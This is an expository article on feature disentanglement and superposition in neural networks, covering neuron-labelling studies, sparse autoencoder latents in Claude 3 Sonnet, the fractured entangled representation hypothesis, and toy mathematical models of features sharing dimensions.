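# Feature Disentanglement in Language and Vision Models

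## What is a feature, and what does it mean for features to vary independently?

Feature disentanglement is a line of research that tries to describe what happens inside a neural network in terms of separate, recognisable properties of the input, such as a cat's ear in a photograph or a bug in a piece of code. Its premise is that networks turn their inputs into such properties, and that each can be present or absent regardless of the others. Researchers call a representation disentangled when a separate part of it encodes each independently varying property, so that one can change without the others. Much of the current work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal computations produce its behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of that field, lists its aims as evaluating, predicting and controlling what models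 do.

### Neurons, activations and directions

AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, takes the pixel values of a photograph and returns a score for each of 1,000 categories, some of which are kinds of cat. *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks* (2026) formally describes such a classifier as a function from inputs to a list of class scores, which the network computes through a sequence of intermediate transformations called layers. Each layer consists of neurons. A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight learned in training, adds up the products, and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function, often one that replaces negative values with zero. The activation of a layer is the vector (the list of numbers) that its neurons produce for a particular input, so a layer of 4,096 neurons represents each photograph as a point in a 4,096-dimensional space.

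AlexNet is a convolutional network. Bengio (2013) explains in *Deep Learning of Representations* that a neuron in such a network depends only on a window of the picture and shares its weights with neurons of the same type at other positions. A type that responds to vertical edges therefore responds to them anywhere in the picture. Barez and colleagues recount that Zeiler and Fergus visualised what AlexNet had learned and found edges in the early layers and increasingly complex patterns in the deeper ones. If anything in AlexNet represents a cat's ear, it is probably in the deeper layers.

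For text, the example is Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model from the company Anthropic and the subject of Templeton and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, a report that first appeared in 2024. A language model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. Claude is a transformer, a type of network in which every token position carries its own vector through the layers. Each layer contains an attention module, which mostly moves information between positions, and an MLP, a feed-forward block that works on each position separately. Neither module replaces the vector. Each adds its output to it, so that after L layers, leaving aside a rescaling step, the vector is

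h_L = h_0 + (attention_1 + MLP_1) + … + (attention_L + MLP_L),

where h_0 is the vector that the token started with. This running sum is the residual stream. Because it is a sum, one can ask what each module contributed to it.

A direction is a fixed vector in the same space as the activations. We measure how strongly an activation points along it by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding the products. For example, in a layer with two neurons, the direction (0.6, 0.8) and the activation (3, 2) give a reading of 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.4. Adding one unit of the direction changes the activation to (3.6, 2.8) and the reading to 4.4. The reading depends on both neurons, so it can't be determined from either one alone.

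A single neuron also defines a direction, the one along its own axis. Inside an MLP, these axes matter to the computation because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately. In the residual stream, the axes have no special role, because one could rotate the whole space and adjust the neighbouring weights to match without changing the model's behaviour. A property could therefore lie along any direction there. Even inside MLPs, many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated properties.

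### What people call a feature

The word "feature" has at least three meanings in this literature, and arguments often slide from one to another.

A feature can mean a property of the input. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, give "mentions a dog" as an example, and treat a property as a rule that assigns a number to every input. For example, "contains a bug" could assign 1 to faulty code and 0 to sound code. Such a rule exists whether or not any network computes it, and it doesn't have to match a word that people already have. Barez and colleagues allow for properties that recur across inputs and matter to a network but lack a natural human description, although most research looks for properties that people can name.

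It can also mean a direction in activation space. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) separates the parts neatly, writing a layer's activation on input x as

a(x) = f_1(x) φ_1 + f_2(x) φ_2 + …

Here the feature is the pattern in the input, φ_i is the vector that encodes it, and f_i(x) is its strength on input x. Suppose AlexNet had such vectors for ears and whiskers. A photograph of a cat with its muzzle hidden would have a high strength for ears and zero for whiskers, but the two vectors would be the same for every photograph. The equation is a hypothesis about networks, because a layer doesn't have to store properties additively along fixed directions.

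In the most demanding sense, a feature is a unit that the network's later computation uses, so changing the unit must change what happens downstream. A property can have a readable direction without meeting that standard. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, cite work by Elazar and colleagues on probes, simple classifiers that researchers train on activations to predict a property named in advance. How accurately a probe could read a property did not correlate with how much the property mattered to the model's task. The unit that the network uses may also not be a single direction. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) reports that, in many cases, some of the units that influence behaviour are products of two vectors, one for an item and one for the role it fills.

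In another usage, which Joshi and colleagues call the dominant one today, a feature is a unit of a dictionary fitted to a network's activations. Since nobody has a list of a trained network's features, researchers fit a dictionary of directions, usually with a sparse autoencoder (a small network that rebuilds each activation from a few directions out of a large learned set). *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) adopts this usage explicitly, but a unit labelled "coffee" that activates on coffins is hardly the property of being about coffee. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) use "feature" for an interpretable property of the input that the model computes and "latent" for a unit of the fitted dictionary. A latent may match one feature, part of one, a blend of several, or none, and it takes evidence to determine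 which. Theirs is the safest vocabulary, provided we add the condition that the network uses the property.

### What "independent" can mean

Ears and whiskers show why "independent" needs similar care. Imagine 1,000 photographs, of which 100 show cat ears and 100 show whiskers. Statistical independence means that knowing about one property tells nothing about the other:

P(ears and whiskers) = P(ears) × P(whiskers).

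If ears and whiskers were independent by this measure, about 10 photographs would show both. A real collection might have 90, because cats have both, so the two properties are strongly dependent. They are still causally independent, which means that one property can change while the rest stay fixed. A retoucher can erase the whiskers and leave the ears, and a cat peering over the back of a sofa may show only its ears.

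The causal test can change either the input, by retouching the photograph, or the network's state, by reducing the activation along the whisker direction in the middle of AlexNet's computation. The second version tests whether the reading for ears and the effect of ears on the class scores stay the same. Success with the photograph does not guarantee success inside the network, which may have learned a single "cat face" detector that covers both whiskers and ears.

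Geometric independence in the loose sense requires only that each property have its own direction, while the strict sense requires the directions to be perpendicular. For example, if the direction for ears is (1, 0) and the direction for whiskers is (0.6, 0.8), a picture with whiskers at strength 2 and no ears has the activation (1.2, 1.6). Its component along the ear direction is 1.2, a false signal that researchers call interference. If the directions were perpendicular, this component would be zero. A space can have only as many mutually perpendicular directions as it has dimensions, so a layer that stores more features than dimensions must let some directions overlap, which is called superposition.

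Features can be independent in one of these senses but not in another. Two properties that nearly always occur together can still have perpendicular directions. Perpendicular directions also do not ensure separate effects, because a later neuron may fire only when the whiskers and ears readings are both high. Removing the whiskers then also removes whatever the ears contributed through that neuron.

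In code, "contains a bug" and "is in C" can vary independently. A division by zero can occur in Python or in C, and correct code exists in both, so this holds even if the C programs in some collection happen to have more bugs. A line of code is normally in only one language, so "is in Python" and "is in C" do not vary independently, and it makes more sense to treat them as two values of one property. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller, Lee and colleagues, 2025) splits sentiment into yes-or-no variables for positive, neutral and negative to measure how well a method finds each. These variables cannot vary independently either, and no method should be penalized for that.

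Mueller and colleagues note that if two properties always appear together in the data, no method can separate them without further assumptions, but even a couple of examples in which they differ make separation possible in theory. Some properties also cause others. *Disentangled Representation Learning* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes a scene with a lamp and a swinging pendulum, in which the lamp's position and the pendulum's angle together determine the shadow. Moving the pendulum while holding the shadow still would violate the physics of the scene. The premise that each property varies "whatever the others do" therefore fits ears and whiskers much better than it fits a pendulum and its shadow.

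### Building a representation, or reading one

The goal of separating such properties predates today's language models. In *Representation Learning*, Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012) argued that a good representation should disentangle the "factors of variation" behind the data. For example, the light sources, object shapes and surface materials in a scene tend to change independently of one another, but their effects are mixed together in the pixels of a photograph. They distinguished disentanglement from invariance: a representation that is invariant to lighting discards information about it, while a disentangled one stores that information separately, which is preferable when nobody knows in advance which tasks will need it. *Disentangling Factors of Variation via Generative Entangling* (2012) gives the example of faces, where one task may need only the expression and another only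 the person's identity. A representation that separates the two would serve both tasks.

Researchers in the field that grew from this call design networks to have the property. They choose the architecture, add terms that reward separation to the training objective, and often use data whose factors are known. One such dataset, Shape3D, has six factors: the object's size, shape and colour, the wall and floor colours, and the viewing angle. For this setting, Wang and colleagues also give a strict definition from Higgins and colleagues, which expresses causal independence algebraically. The definition divides the possible changes to a scene into families G_1, …, G_n, one for wall colour, one for object size, and so on. A representation Z is disentangled if it divides into matching parts Z_1, …, Z_n such that changes from G_i affect only Z_i.

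The later project starts from a network already trained for another purpose. Anthropic reported in October 2023 that it had used dictionary learning on a very small language model to find coherent units for uppercase text, DNA sequences and surnames in citations, among other things. The company compares this to written language, in which letters combine to make words and words combine to make sentences. In the same way, neurons combine to make features, and features combine to make internal states. The work on Claude 3 Sonnet, published in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, applied the approach to a far larger model. It expressed each activation approximately as a sum of learned directions, only a small fraction of which were active at a time.

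Mueller and colleagues distinguish disentangled representation learning, which learns a representation from scratch, from interpretability, which seeks a simplified causal account of an existing network. Someone who builds a representation and finds ears and whiskers tangled together can change the training and try again, and can check the result against known factors. Interpretability researchers have no such factors to check against. If their method returns tangled features, the method may have failed, or the network may never have separated them. If it returns cleanly separated units, the separation may come from the method itself, which was trained to produce a small number of active units.

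### One true list, or a useful one

In its strong form, the premise is that a trained network has one true, complete list of features that do not break down into smaller ones, and that every activation has one correct decomposition into them. Leask and colleagues call this a canonical set of units. *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (2026) pursues something close to it, a set of basic units that remain distinguishable from one another and from combinations of one another even when their directions are not perpendicular. In its weak form, the premise is only that some decomposition is useful for predicting or changing what the network does, though others might serve as well.

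Arithmetic alone cannot determine the right decomposition. The activation (2, 2) is exactly equal to both 2 × (1, 0) + 2 × (0, 1) and 2 × (1, 1). Researchers may prefer the second because it has fewer active entries, but the strong form needs a reason to think that the network's own computation uses that decomposition. The code example has the same ambiguity, since its features could be "bug" and "language" or "bug in Python" and "bug in C". The first list looks natural for a division by zero, but the second looks more natural for a write through a null pointer, a typical C error with no ordinary counterpart in Python.

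The linear representation hypothesis also has strong and weak versions. As Barez and colleagues describe them, the strong version holds that directions are the best representation of every concept, and the weak version holds this for only some concepts. Both versions are about the form that features take. Even if every feature were a direction, the choice of which directions to list as features would remain open, as the two decompositions of (2, 2) show.

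Joshi and colleagues defend a position near the weak form on philosophical grounds. Cartesian and polar coordinates describe the same geometry, and nobody asks which are the real ones. Similarly, on their view, a decomposition is adequate if it preserves the distinctions that the available observations and interventions can reveal. They also warn that settling for usefulness can become an excuse for claiming success on easy tests. The strong form has little direct support so far. Leask and colleagues found that the latents of sparse autoencoders are neither complete nor atomic, and *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) acknowledged that the search for canonical units had not yet found any. Both observations are about the tools, so a true list of features could still exist that current tools miss.

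The choice between the two forms matters for attribution, which means crediting parts of a model with particular features. If there is one true list of features, the claim that a certain weight serves the feature "bug" is either true or false, and researchers can meaningfully ask what fraction of the list they have found. Under the weak form, both the credit and the fraction depend on the chosen decomposition, so someone who chose a different one could get different answers from the same network.

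## Do networks learn features that people can recognise?

The first evidence came from vision. In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) trained a convolutional network to sort photographs by scene and then examined what its neurons responded to. Some responded to particular objects, such as table lamps, although the network's training included no object labels. Their explanation was that scenes consist of objects, so detecting the objects helps to classify the scene.

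### Matching neurons to labelled regions

Looking through the pictures that excite a neuron is slow, and a hopeful observer can see patterns that are not there. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced the observer with a score. They merged five image collections into one, called Broden, whose labels cover 584 kinds of object and 234 kinds of part, as well as materials, textures, scenes and colours. Most of the labels mark exact pixels. They then scored each unit (one type of neuron) as follows:

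1. Run every image through the network and record the unit's activation at each position.
2. Find the level that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of positions.
3. Enlarge the map of activations to the size of the image and mark the region M above that level.
4. Compare M with the region L that carries a given label, such as "cat", across the images with labels of that type.

The score is the intersection over union:

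IoU = (pixels in both M and L) / (pixels in M, in L or in both).

A unit counts as a detector if its best score exceeds 0.04, and it takes the name of the best-matching label. This threshold is lenient, since two regions of 100 pixels each pass if they share only 8 (8/192 ≈ 0.042). But the method also limits the scores of good detectors. If cats fill 5% of the total image area and a unit's marked region M covers 0.5%, the unit scores only 0.1 even when M always lies inside a cat.

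Human raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on scenes, compared with 91% of labels written by people. In the first layer, they accepted only 37% of the automatic labels. A unit can only receive a label that Broden contains. This is most limiting in early layers, where people see shapes and textures that Broden has no labels for. The best available label can also be too broad. For example, one unit in another classifier correlates best with cats but appears to detect left-facing whiskers.

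In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) trained a VGG-16 network to distinguish 365 kinds of scene. The 512 units in its last convolutional layer matched 51 kinds of object, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours, and several units often matched the same concept. One unit detected airplanes, although the training labels named only scenes such as "runway" and "hangar". Its IoU was 9%, but a threshold on its activation separated airplanes from other objects in a different image collection with 85.6% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

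If the list of concepts is long enough, any direction in activation space might match one of them. Network Dissection (2017) tested this by randomly rotating the activations of AlexNet's last convolutional layer, which loses no information but replaces each neuron with a mixture of neurons. The rotated layer matched 80% fewer distinct concepts, so recognisable concepts line up with individual neurons in this network far more than with arbitrary directions.

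The network also uses these units. In VGG-16, the four units whose removal most damaged the recognition of ski resorts were detectors for snow, mountains, houses and trees. With those four set to zero, accuracy at distinguishing ski resorts from other scenes fell from 81.4% to 64.0%. Removing the 20 most important units reduced it to 53.5%, close to guessing, while accuracy over all 365 scenes fell only from 53.3% to 52.6%. Bau and colleagues also intervened in a network that generates pictures of churches. Removing 20 tree units erased more than half of the tree pixels, left other objects intact and revealed parts of buildings that the trees had covered. Doors were less independent of their surroundings, since activating door units could add a door to a building but not to the sky or a tree.

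### Curves, dog heads, and a neuron for cats and cars

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied fewer neurons in much more detail. Their main example was InceptionV1, an image classifier. A family of neurons in one of its early layers responds to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, and each neuron responds most strongly to a different orientation.

The researchers offered seven arguments that these neurons detect curves. When they optimised an image to maximise such a neuron's activation, the result was a curve. The photographs that activated the neuron most strongly contained curves at the expected orientation. Artificial drawings of such curves also activated it, while straight lines and sharp corners had little effect. As they rotated a photograph, one neuron's activation gradually fell to zero and its neighbour in the family became active. The incoming weights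 implement an understandable method for detecting curves, and the neurons that receive the output respond to things made of curves, such as circles and spirals. Finally, weights that the researchers set by hand to follow this method reproduced much of the original neurons' behaviour.

Few claims about single neurons have as much support as this one. There is less evidence for more complex features, because some of these tests become laborious. Olah and colleagues described a neuron deeper in InceptionV1 that responds to dog heads from any angle and receives inputs from neurons for eyes, snouts, fur and tongues. They relied mainly on optimised images and photographs, though they could again examine the weights.

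Researchers have found some features that nobody had thought to look for. One family of neurons responds where a picture has fine detail on one side and smooth, blurry content on the other. This combination often marks the edge of an object in front of an out-of-focus background. People can recognise the property once someone describes it, but they would probably not have listed it as a concept in advance.

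Other neurons did not fit any single description. The best-known, labelled 4e:55, responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Images optimised to excite it contain cat eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, which suggests that it does not detect some subtle quality that cats and cars share. Such neurons are called polysemantic. The activation of 4e:55 alone doesn't show whether a photograph contains a cat or a car. Polysemantic neurons also make weights harder to interpret, because if a neuron with five meanings feeds into another with five, a single weight stands for 25 possible connections between meanings. Olah and colleagues thought that polysemantic neurons arise because networks spread features across many neurons to represent more of them.

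They still believed that most neurons, or if not neurons then other directions, are understandable. This was an expert judgement based on thousands of hours of examining neurons, and they acknowledged that many researchers disagreed. Part of the disagreement was about what counts as detecting something. For example, a neuron that responds to a texture common on dogs may be hard to distinguish from one that responds to dogs.

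### A latent for errors in code

Templeton and colleagues examined a random sample of neurons in Claude 3 Sonnet and found that they typically fired in several unrelated contexts. Latents from a sparse autoencoder fitted to the model's middle layer were much easier to interpret. Most of these latents were also not copies of individual neurons, since for 82% of the latents tested, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation with the latent above 0.3.

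One of these latents relates directly to the property "contains a bug". The researchers first noticed it on a short Python function for adding two numbers, where the variable "right" was misspelled as "rihgt". The latent fired almost continuously from the misspelling onwards. It also fired on similar bugs in C and Scheme, and on divisions by zero and invalid function inputs, which involve no misspelling. It did not fire on typing errors in English prose. The texts that activated it most strongly included code that writes through a null pointer.

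These tests show what activates the latent, but not whether the model uses it. The researchers therefore forced it to chosen values while the model ran:

- With correct code in the prompt and the latent forced high, the model produced an error message for an error that did not exist.
- With faulty code and the latent forced strongly negative, the model predicted the output that the code would have given without the bug.
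- When the prompt also ended with the symbol ">>>", which invites a new line of Python, forcing the latent negative led the model to rewrite the code correctly. This last result depended on the exact wording of the prompt.

Together, the tests are good evidence that Claude 3 Sonnet represents something close to "this code contains an error", independently of the programming language, and that its later computation uses this representation. The latent may not cover every error, and Templeton and colleagues suspected that many other latents represent particular kinds of error.

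Other latents responded to the same concept across human languages. One that fires on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge had the highest average activation of any latent on the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article. This held in every language tested, including Russian, Korean and Greek, even after the researchers removed English words in brackets. The latent also fired on pictures of the bridge, although the autoencoder was trained only on text. These results show that it does not just detect the English words "Golden Gate".

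*Beyond Language* (2026) looked for something similar, a subspace (a set of directions taken together) that encodes a concept regardless of the format in which it appears. It used nine of 18 concepts to find the subspace, then tested the other nine. Probes identified the right concept 29–43% of the time, compared with 5.6% for guessing. The shared structure therefore extends to new concepts, but it is too weak for probes to identify the right one most of the time.

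### Testing an interpretation

A label such as "code error" makes at least two separate claims about when a latent fires. Specificity asks whether the concept is present when the latent fires. Sensitivity asks whether the latent fires when the concept is present:

specificity = P(concept present | latent fires)

sensitivity = P(latent fires | concept present)

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 programs contain a bug, and a latent fires on 40 programs, 36 of them buggy. Its specificity is 36/40, or 90% (statisticians call this precision and use "specificity" for something else), but its sensitivity is only 36/100. Anyone who looked only at the programs on which it fired would think "bug" was an excellent name for it, and would not see the 64 buggy programs it missed.

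To measure specificity, Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus, another Anthropic model, grade how well a proposed label matched the text on which a latent fired, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (cleanly identifies the text). The model graded about 1,000 activations for each of four latents, which the researchers had chosen because their meanings seemed straightforward. The strongest activations matched their labels well, but weaker ones fit less well. For example, the Golden Gate Bridge latent fired weakly on text about other San Francisco landmarks, and a latent for bridges, tunnels and other transport links fired weakly on instructions about which holes to put mechanical parts through.

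This is a problem for the common practice of naming a unit after its strongest examples. Strong activations are rare, so the name may describe only a small minority of the occasions when the unit fires. Templeton and colleagues suggested that a weak activation could express low confidence or a related idea, but that the mismatch could also come from interference, a flaw in the dictionary, or a slightly wrong label. They were somewhat reassured that the largest activations have the most effect on the model's behaviour.

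*Curve Detectors*, by Nick Cammarata and co-authors, examines the same objection for a single neuron in InceptionV1. Cammarata classified more than 800 images by hand, from all activation levels, without seeing how strongly the neuron had responded to each. When it fired strongly, the images reliably contained curves. But it fired on only 11% of image regions, and usually weakly. Most of the images he classified as curves were ones on which it fired weakly or not at all, because there were so many more of those.

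The researchers argued that counting every activation equally gives too much importance to tiny ones, so they weighted each activation by its strength. For example, if a neuron fires 990 times at strength 1 and 10 times at strength 50, the strong activations make up 1% of the count but about a third of the weighted total (500 of 1,490). By this measure, clear and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the activity of the neuron they studied. Much of the other 45% may also come from curves, because tracing the activations back to the previous layer revealed faint curves that Cammarata had missed. Weighting only partly answers the objection, because a later neuron could still depend on small differences among weak activations.

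Sensitivity is harder to measure than specificity. Cammarata and his co-authors chose not to report it from photographs because errors in labelling the many weak cases would have dominated the result. Artificial curves avoid this problem because whoever draws a curve knows it is there. The neurons responded to drawn curves of many sizes and colours, though tiny changes in orientation or curvature sometimes altered the response drastically. Abstract concepts in text have no equivalent of a drawn curve. Templeton and colleagues ran a multilingual test, but it was only a basic check. They could not find an unbiased way to generate text about a concept. They also noted that a latent might represent something narrower than its label, in which case it should not fire on much of that text.

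Intervention tests a third claim, that the unit affects the output as its label predicts. When the researchers forced the Golden Gate Bridge latent to ten times its normal maximum, Claude began to describe itself as the bridge. This shows that the latent can influence the output in a way that fits its label. It is weaker evidence about what the latent does at ordinary strengths, because the latent never reaches such a value in normal use. The ski-resort experiment is more informative about ordinary behaviour, since removing a unit shows what its normal activity contributed.

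### The case for fracture and entanglement

All of this evidence concerns selected neurons and latents. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) argued that the organisation of the whole network may be much worse than such examples suggest. In their fractured entangled representation hypothesis, they propose that when networks are trained in the usual way, the information behind a single concept tends to split into redundant pieces that the network uses in different contexts (fracture). They also propose that these pieces become entangled with unrelated ones, so that changing hair colour in a generated picture might also change the trees in the background. Ideally, a network would represent each concept once and keep it separate from the others.

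The test used networks small enough to inspect completely. Each network draws a single image by taking a pixel's position (its horizontal and vertical coordinates and its distance from the centre) and returning that pixel's hue, saturation and brightness. Running the network on every position produces the whole image, along with a picture for each neuron showing where that neuron is active. Researchers can therefore see the network's full behaviour, which is impossible for a language model.

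Kumar and colleagues mainly compared two networks that draw the same skull. The first came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors chose the images they liked from a set of 15, and an evolutionary algorithm produced new ones by changing the networks' weights and occasionally adding neurons. There was no target image. The researchers rearranged this network into ordinary layers without changing its computation. To make the second network, they gave the same layered architecture new random weights and trained it to reproduce the skull by gradient descent, which adjusts weights step by step to reduce error.

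The evolved and trained networks produced outputs that looked identical, but their internal neurons looked different. In the evolved network, left–right symmetry appeared in the early layers and persisted, and separate neurons corresponded to the skull's outline, eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained network, the hidden layers contained an irregular patchwork, and symmetry appeared only at the output.

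Changing single weights made the difference clearer. In the evolved network, gradually varying one weight changed the width of the mouth and varying another made one eye wink, and the result still looked like a skull. In the trained network, varying a weight distorted the picture with no obvious meaning and usually broke the symmetry. The same contrast appeared with two other Picbreeder images. The published examples show both networks at their best, but the researchers also released the complete set.

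*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) argues in causal terms that two networks can match in every observation and still respond differently to interventions. Kumar and colleagues also suggested that polysemantic neurons result from fracture and entanglement. Olah and colleagues instead view such neurons as an efficient way to store many features, which may themselves be orderly.

### How far the skull carries over to large models

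The rotation of AlexNet shows that an orderly representation can look disordered when viewed along the wrong axes. Kumar and colleagues considered it unlikely that the trained skull network has neat features hidden in this way, along directions that do not match its neurons. They examined the activations along a different set of axes and also varied the weights along random directions, which does not favour any choice of axes. Only the evolved network produced meaningful variations.

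A more serious difficulty is that one picture provides very little to learn from. The mouth has only one width in the training data, so the network cannot learn from it that the mouth could vary separately from the eyes. Mueller and colleagues' point about properties that always occur together applies here. The evolved network had a richer history, because its ancestors produced symmetric patterns and then simple faces long before any produced something like a skull. It is fairer to criticise the trained network for lacking symmetry, since the image it learned from was symmetric.

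Kumar and colleagues accept that training on many skulls might produce a unified representation, but leave that experiment to others. They doubt that more data would be enough, because topics at the frontier of knowledge will always have few examples. They also do not blame gradient descent alone. In earlier work by Woolley and Stanley, the same kind of evolutionary algorithm produced more bloated networks when it had to reproduce a fixed target image, which suggests that the open-ended search mattered more than the method of changing the weights.

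Kumar and colleagues' evidence from large models is indirect. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three trials, but gave 10 as the total of 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese each time. They inferred that it used different procedures for stationery and animals. It might equally have used one procedure for addition but given it the wrong numbers, and the wrong answers alone don't show which explanation is right. The later GPT-4 did not make this mistake, which could mean either that its representation had become unified or that its separate pieces now covered more cases. In 2025, GPT-4o could replace numbers at given positions in a list but failed to do the same with words in a sentence. The second task is harder in one respect, because changing "I" to "we" makes the next word, "am", ungrammatical.

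*Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) gives more direct evidence from small transformers trained on artificial sequences whose underlying structure divides into independent parts. A model could encode every combination of the parts jointly, or it could use a factored encoding, with separate directions for each part. In one comparison, the joint encoding would vary in 242 dimensions and the factored one in 10, which match the numbers for five independent parts with three states each (3^5 − 1 and 5 × 2). The transformers learned the factored encoding. Ordinary training can therefore produce separate representations when the data contain enough independent variation, though real text rarely divides so cleanly.

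*Are UFOs Real?* (2026), a follow-up to the skull experiments, also gives a more mixed picture of large models. It notes that the most striking signs of fracture come from older or smaller models. It also reports simple, regular activation patterns for some topics in language models, which it presents as a sign of good representations, but cautions that many overlapping rules of thumb may still hide fracture in modern models.

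In Claude 3 Sonnet, a single latent responds strongly to the Golden Gate Bridge across languages, which probably would not happen if the model had a separate representation of the bridge for each language. A fractured concept would tend to produce several latents with high specificity but low sensitivity, each firing in only some of the contexts where the concept appears. The suspected family of code-error latents could be an example, or its members could represent different kinds of error. Specificity tests cannot distinguish these possibilities, and researchers have measured sensitivity far less thoroughly.

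## How can a layer hold more features than it has neurons?

Polysemantic neurons, such as the one that responds to both cats and cars, would make sense if networks had more features to store than neurons to store them in. The standard explanation of how this could work starts from the linear representation hypothesis. It writes a layer's activation h as the sum of strengths and directions that we met earlier:

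h(x) ≈ f_1(x) w_1 + f_2(x) w_2 + … + f_N(x) w_N.

Here w_i is the direction of feature i, and the number of features N can be much larger than d, the number of neurons in the layer. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) adds a sparsity condition, which requires that only a few of the strengths be nonzero on any one input. Describing all text might take a million concepts, but a single sentence involves few of them.

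### Superposition is not the same as polysemanticity

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, define superposition by two conditions. First, the direction of each feature overlaps with at least one other, meaning that their dot product is not zero. Second, some decoder (a function that estimates the strengths from h) recovers every feature accurately. The measure of accuracy is

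R² = 1 − (mean squared error) / (variance of the feature's strength),

which is 1 for perfect recovery and 0 for always guessing the average.

A neuron can respond to both cats and cars even if its network stores no more features than it has neurons, so such a neuron is not enough to show superposition. Suppose that a layer has two neurons and stores cats along (1, 0) and cars along (0, 1), so that each neuron has one meaning. Rotating both directions by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). Both neurons now respond to both features, so both are polysemantic. But the directions are still perpendicular, and rotating them back restores the original values, so there is no superposition. Shi and colleagues use this rotation to distinguish polysemanticity from superposition. They also describe experiments by Lecomte and colleagues in which polysemantic neurons arose even though the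 network had enough room to give each feature its own dimension, because the random starting weights happened to favour the same neuron for several features.

Overlapping directions do not always cause interference. In the earlier example, whiskers at strength 2 along (0.6, 0.8) gave a false ear signal of 1.2 only because we read the ears along their own direction, (1, 0). If we read them with the vector (1, −0.75) instead, the whiskers contribute 1.2 − 1.2 = 0, while ears at strength 1 still read as 1. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) calls the vector that stores a feature its representation vector and the vector that reads it its probe vector. For a clean reading, each probe vector must be perpendicular to the representation vectors of all the other features. This is possible for two features in two dimensions, but not for all features at once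 when there are more features than dimensions.

### Two features in one neuron

Shi and colleagues work through the smallest case, in which two features, f_1 and f_2, share a single neuron. Each feature is independently on (1) with probability p and off (0) otherwise. The neuron stores their difference, h = f_1 − f_2. The decoder estimates f_1 as ReLU(h) and f_2 as ReLU(−h), where ReLU is a function that replaces negative numbers with zero.

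| f_1 | f_2 | Probability | h | Estimate of f_1 | Estimate of f_2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | (1 − p)² | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | p(1 − p) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | p(1 − p) | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | p² | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The estimates are wrong only when both features are on. This happens with probability p², and the squared error for each feature is then 1, so the mean squared error is p². The variance of an on-off feature is p(1 − p), which gives

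R² = 1 − p² / (p(1 − p)) = 1 − p/(1 − p).

For p = 0.05, R² is about 0.95. For p = 0.3, it is only 0.57.

A linear decoder can only scale h and add a constant, so its best R² is the squared correlation between the feature and h. Since f_1 and f_2 are independent and contribute equally to the variance of h, this R² is 1/2 for every p. The ReLU decoder therefore does better only when p is below 1/3. For rare features, a linear probe's R² of 0.5 might suggest that the network had half lost the feature, even though a ReLU decoder recovers it almost perfectly.

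The alternative to sharing is to store f_1 exactly and always guess the average for f_2. The total squared error is then p(1 − p), compared with 2p² for sharing. At p = 0.05, sharing reduces the error from 0.0475 to 0.005, but at p = 0.3 it only reduces it from 0.21 to 0.18, and above 1/3 it increases the error. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), the report that popularised the idea, found a similar trade-off in small networks trained to compress features into fewer dimensions and reconstruct them. As Shi and colleagues summarise the results, the networks gave some features their own dimension, made others share and dropped the rest, depending on how rare and how important they were.

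### Three features in a plane

Three features can share two dimensions if their directions point 120 degrees apart, so that the dot product of any two is −1/2. When only one feature is on, with strength 1, the readings along the three directions are 1, −1/2 and −1/2. A ReLU sets the negative readings to zero, which recovers the features exactly. When two features are on, each with strength 1, their readings are 1/2 each, so the decoder recovers the right features at half their strength. When all three are on equally, the directions add up to zero, so the activation is the same as when no features are on, and no decoder can distinguish the two cases.

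Superposition works because features rarely occur together, so decoding is least accurate on the combinations needed to test causal independence. In the one-neuron example, the features are statistically independent by construction, and either can change alone in the input. At p = 0.05, about 25 of every 10,000 inputs have both features on, and the decoder is right about f_1 on the other 9,975. But to test causal independence, we would keep f_1 on and switch f_2 on as well, and the estimate of f_1 would then fall from 1 to 0.

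Training can make it harder to vary features independently. *Toy Models of Superposition* reports that features that rarely occur together tend to share the same small group of dimensions, while features that often occur together sometimes merge into one. Features that share dimensions interfere when someone combines them, and merged features no longer have separate directions to vary.

### How wide a layer has to be

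The examples above exaggerate the problem, because directions in one or two dimensions have to overlap heavily. For N directions of length 1 in d dimensions, the largest overlap must be at least

√((N − d) / (d(N − 1))).

This overlap is 0.5 for three directions in a plane, but only about 0.016 for a million directions in 4,096 dimensions. In a layer of that size, one active feature can have little effect on the reading of another. But small effects can add up. Twenty active features with overlaps of about 0.016 could create a false signal of about 0.31 if they all shifted the reading the same way.

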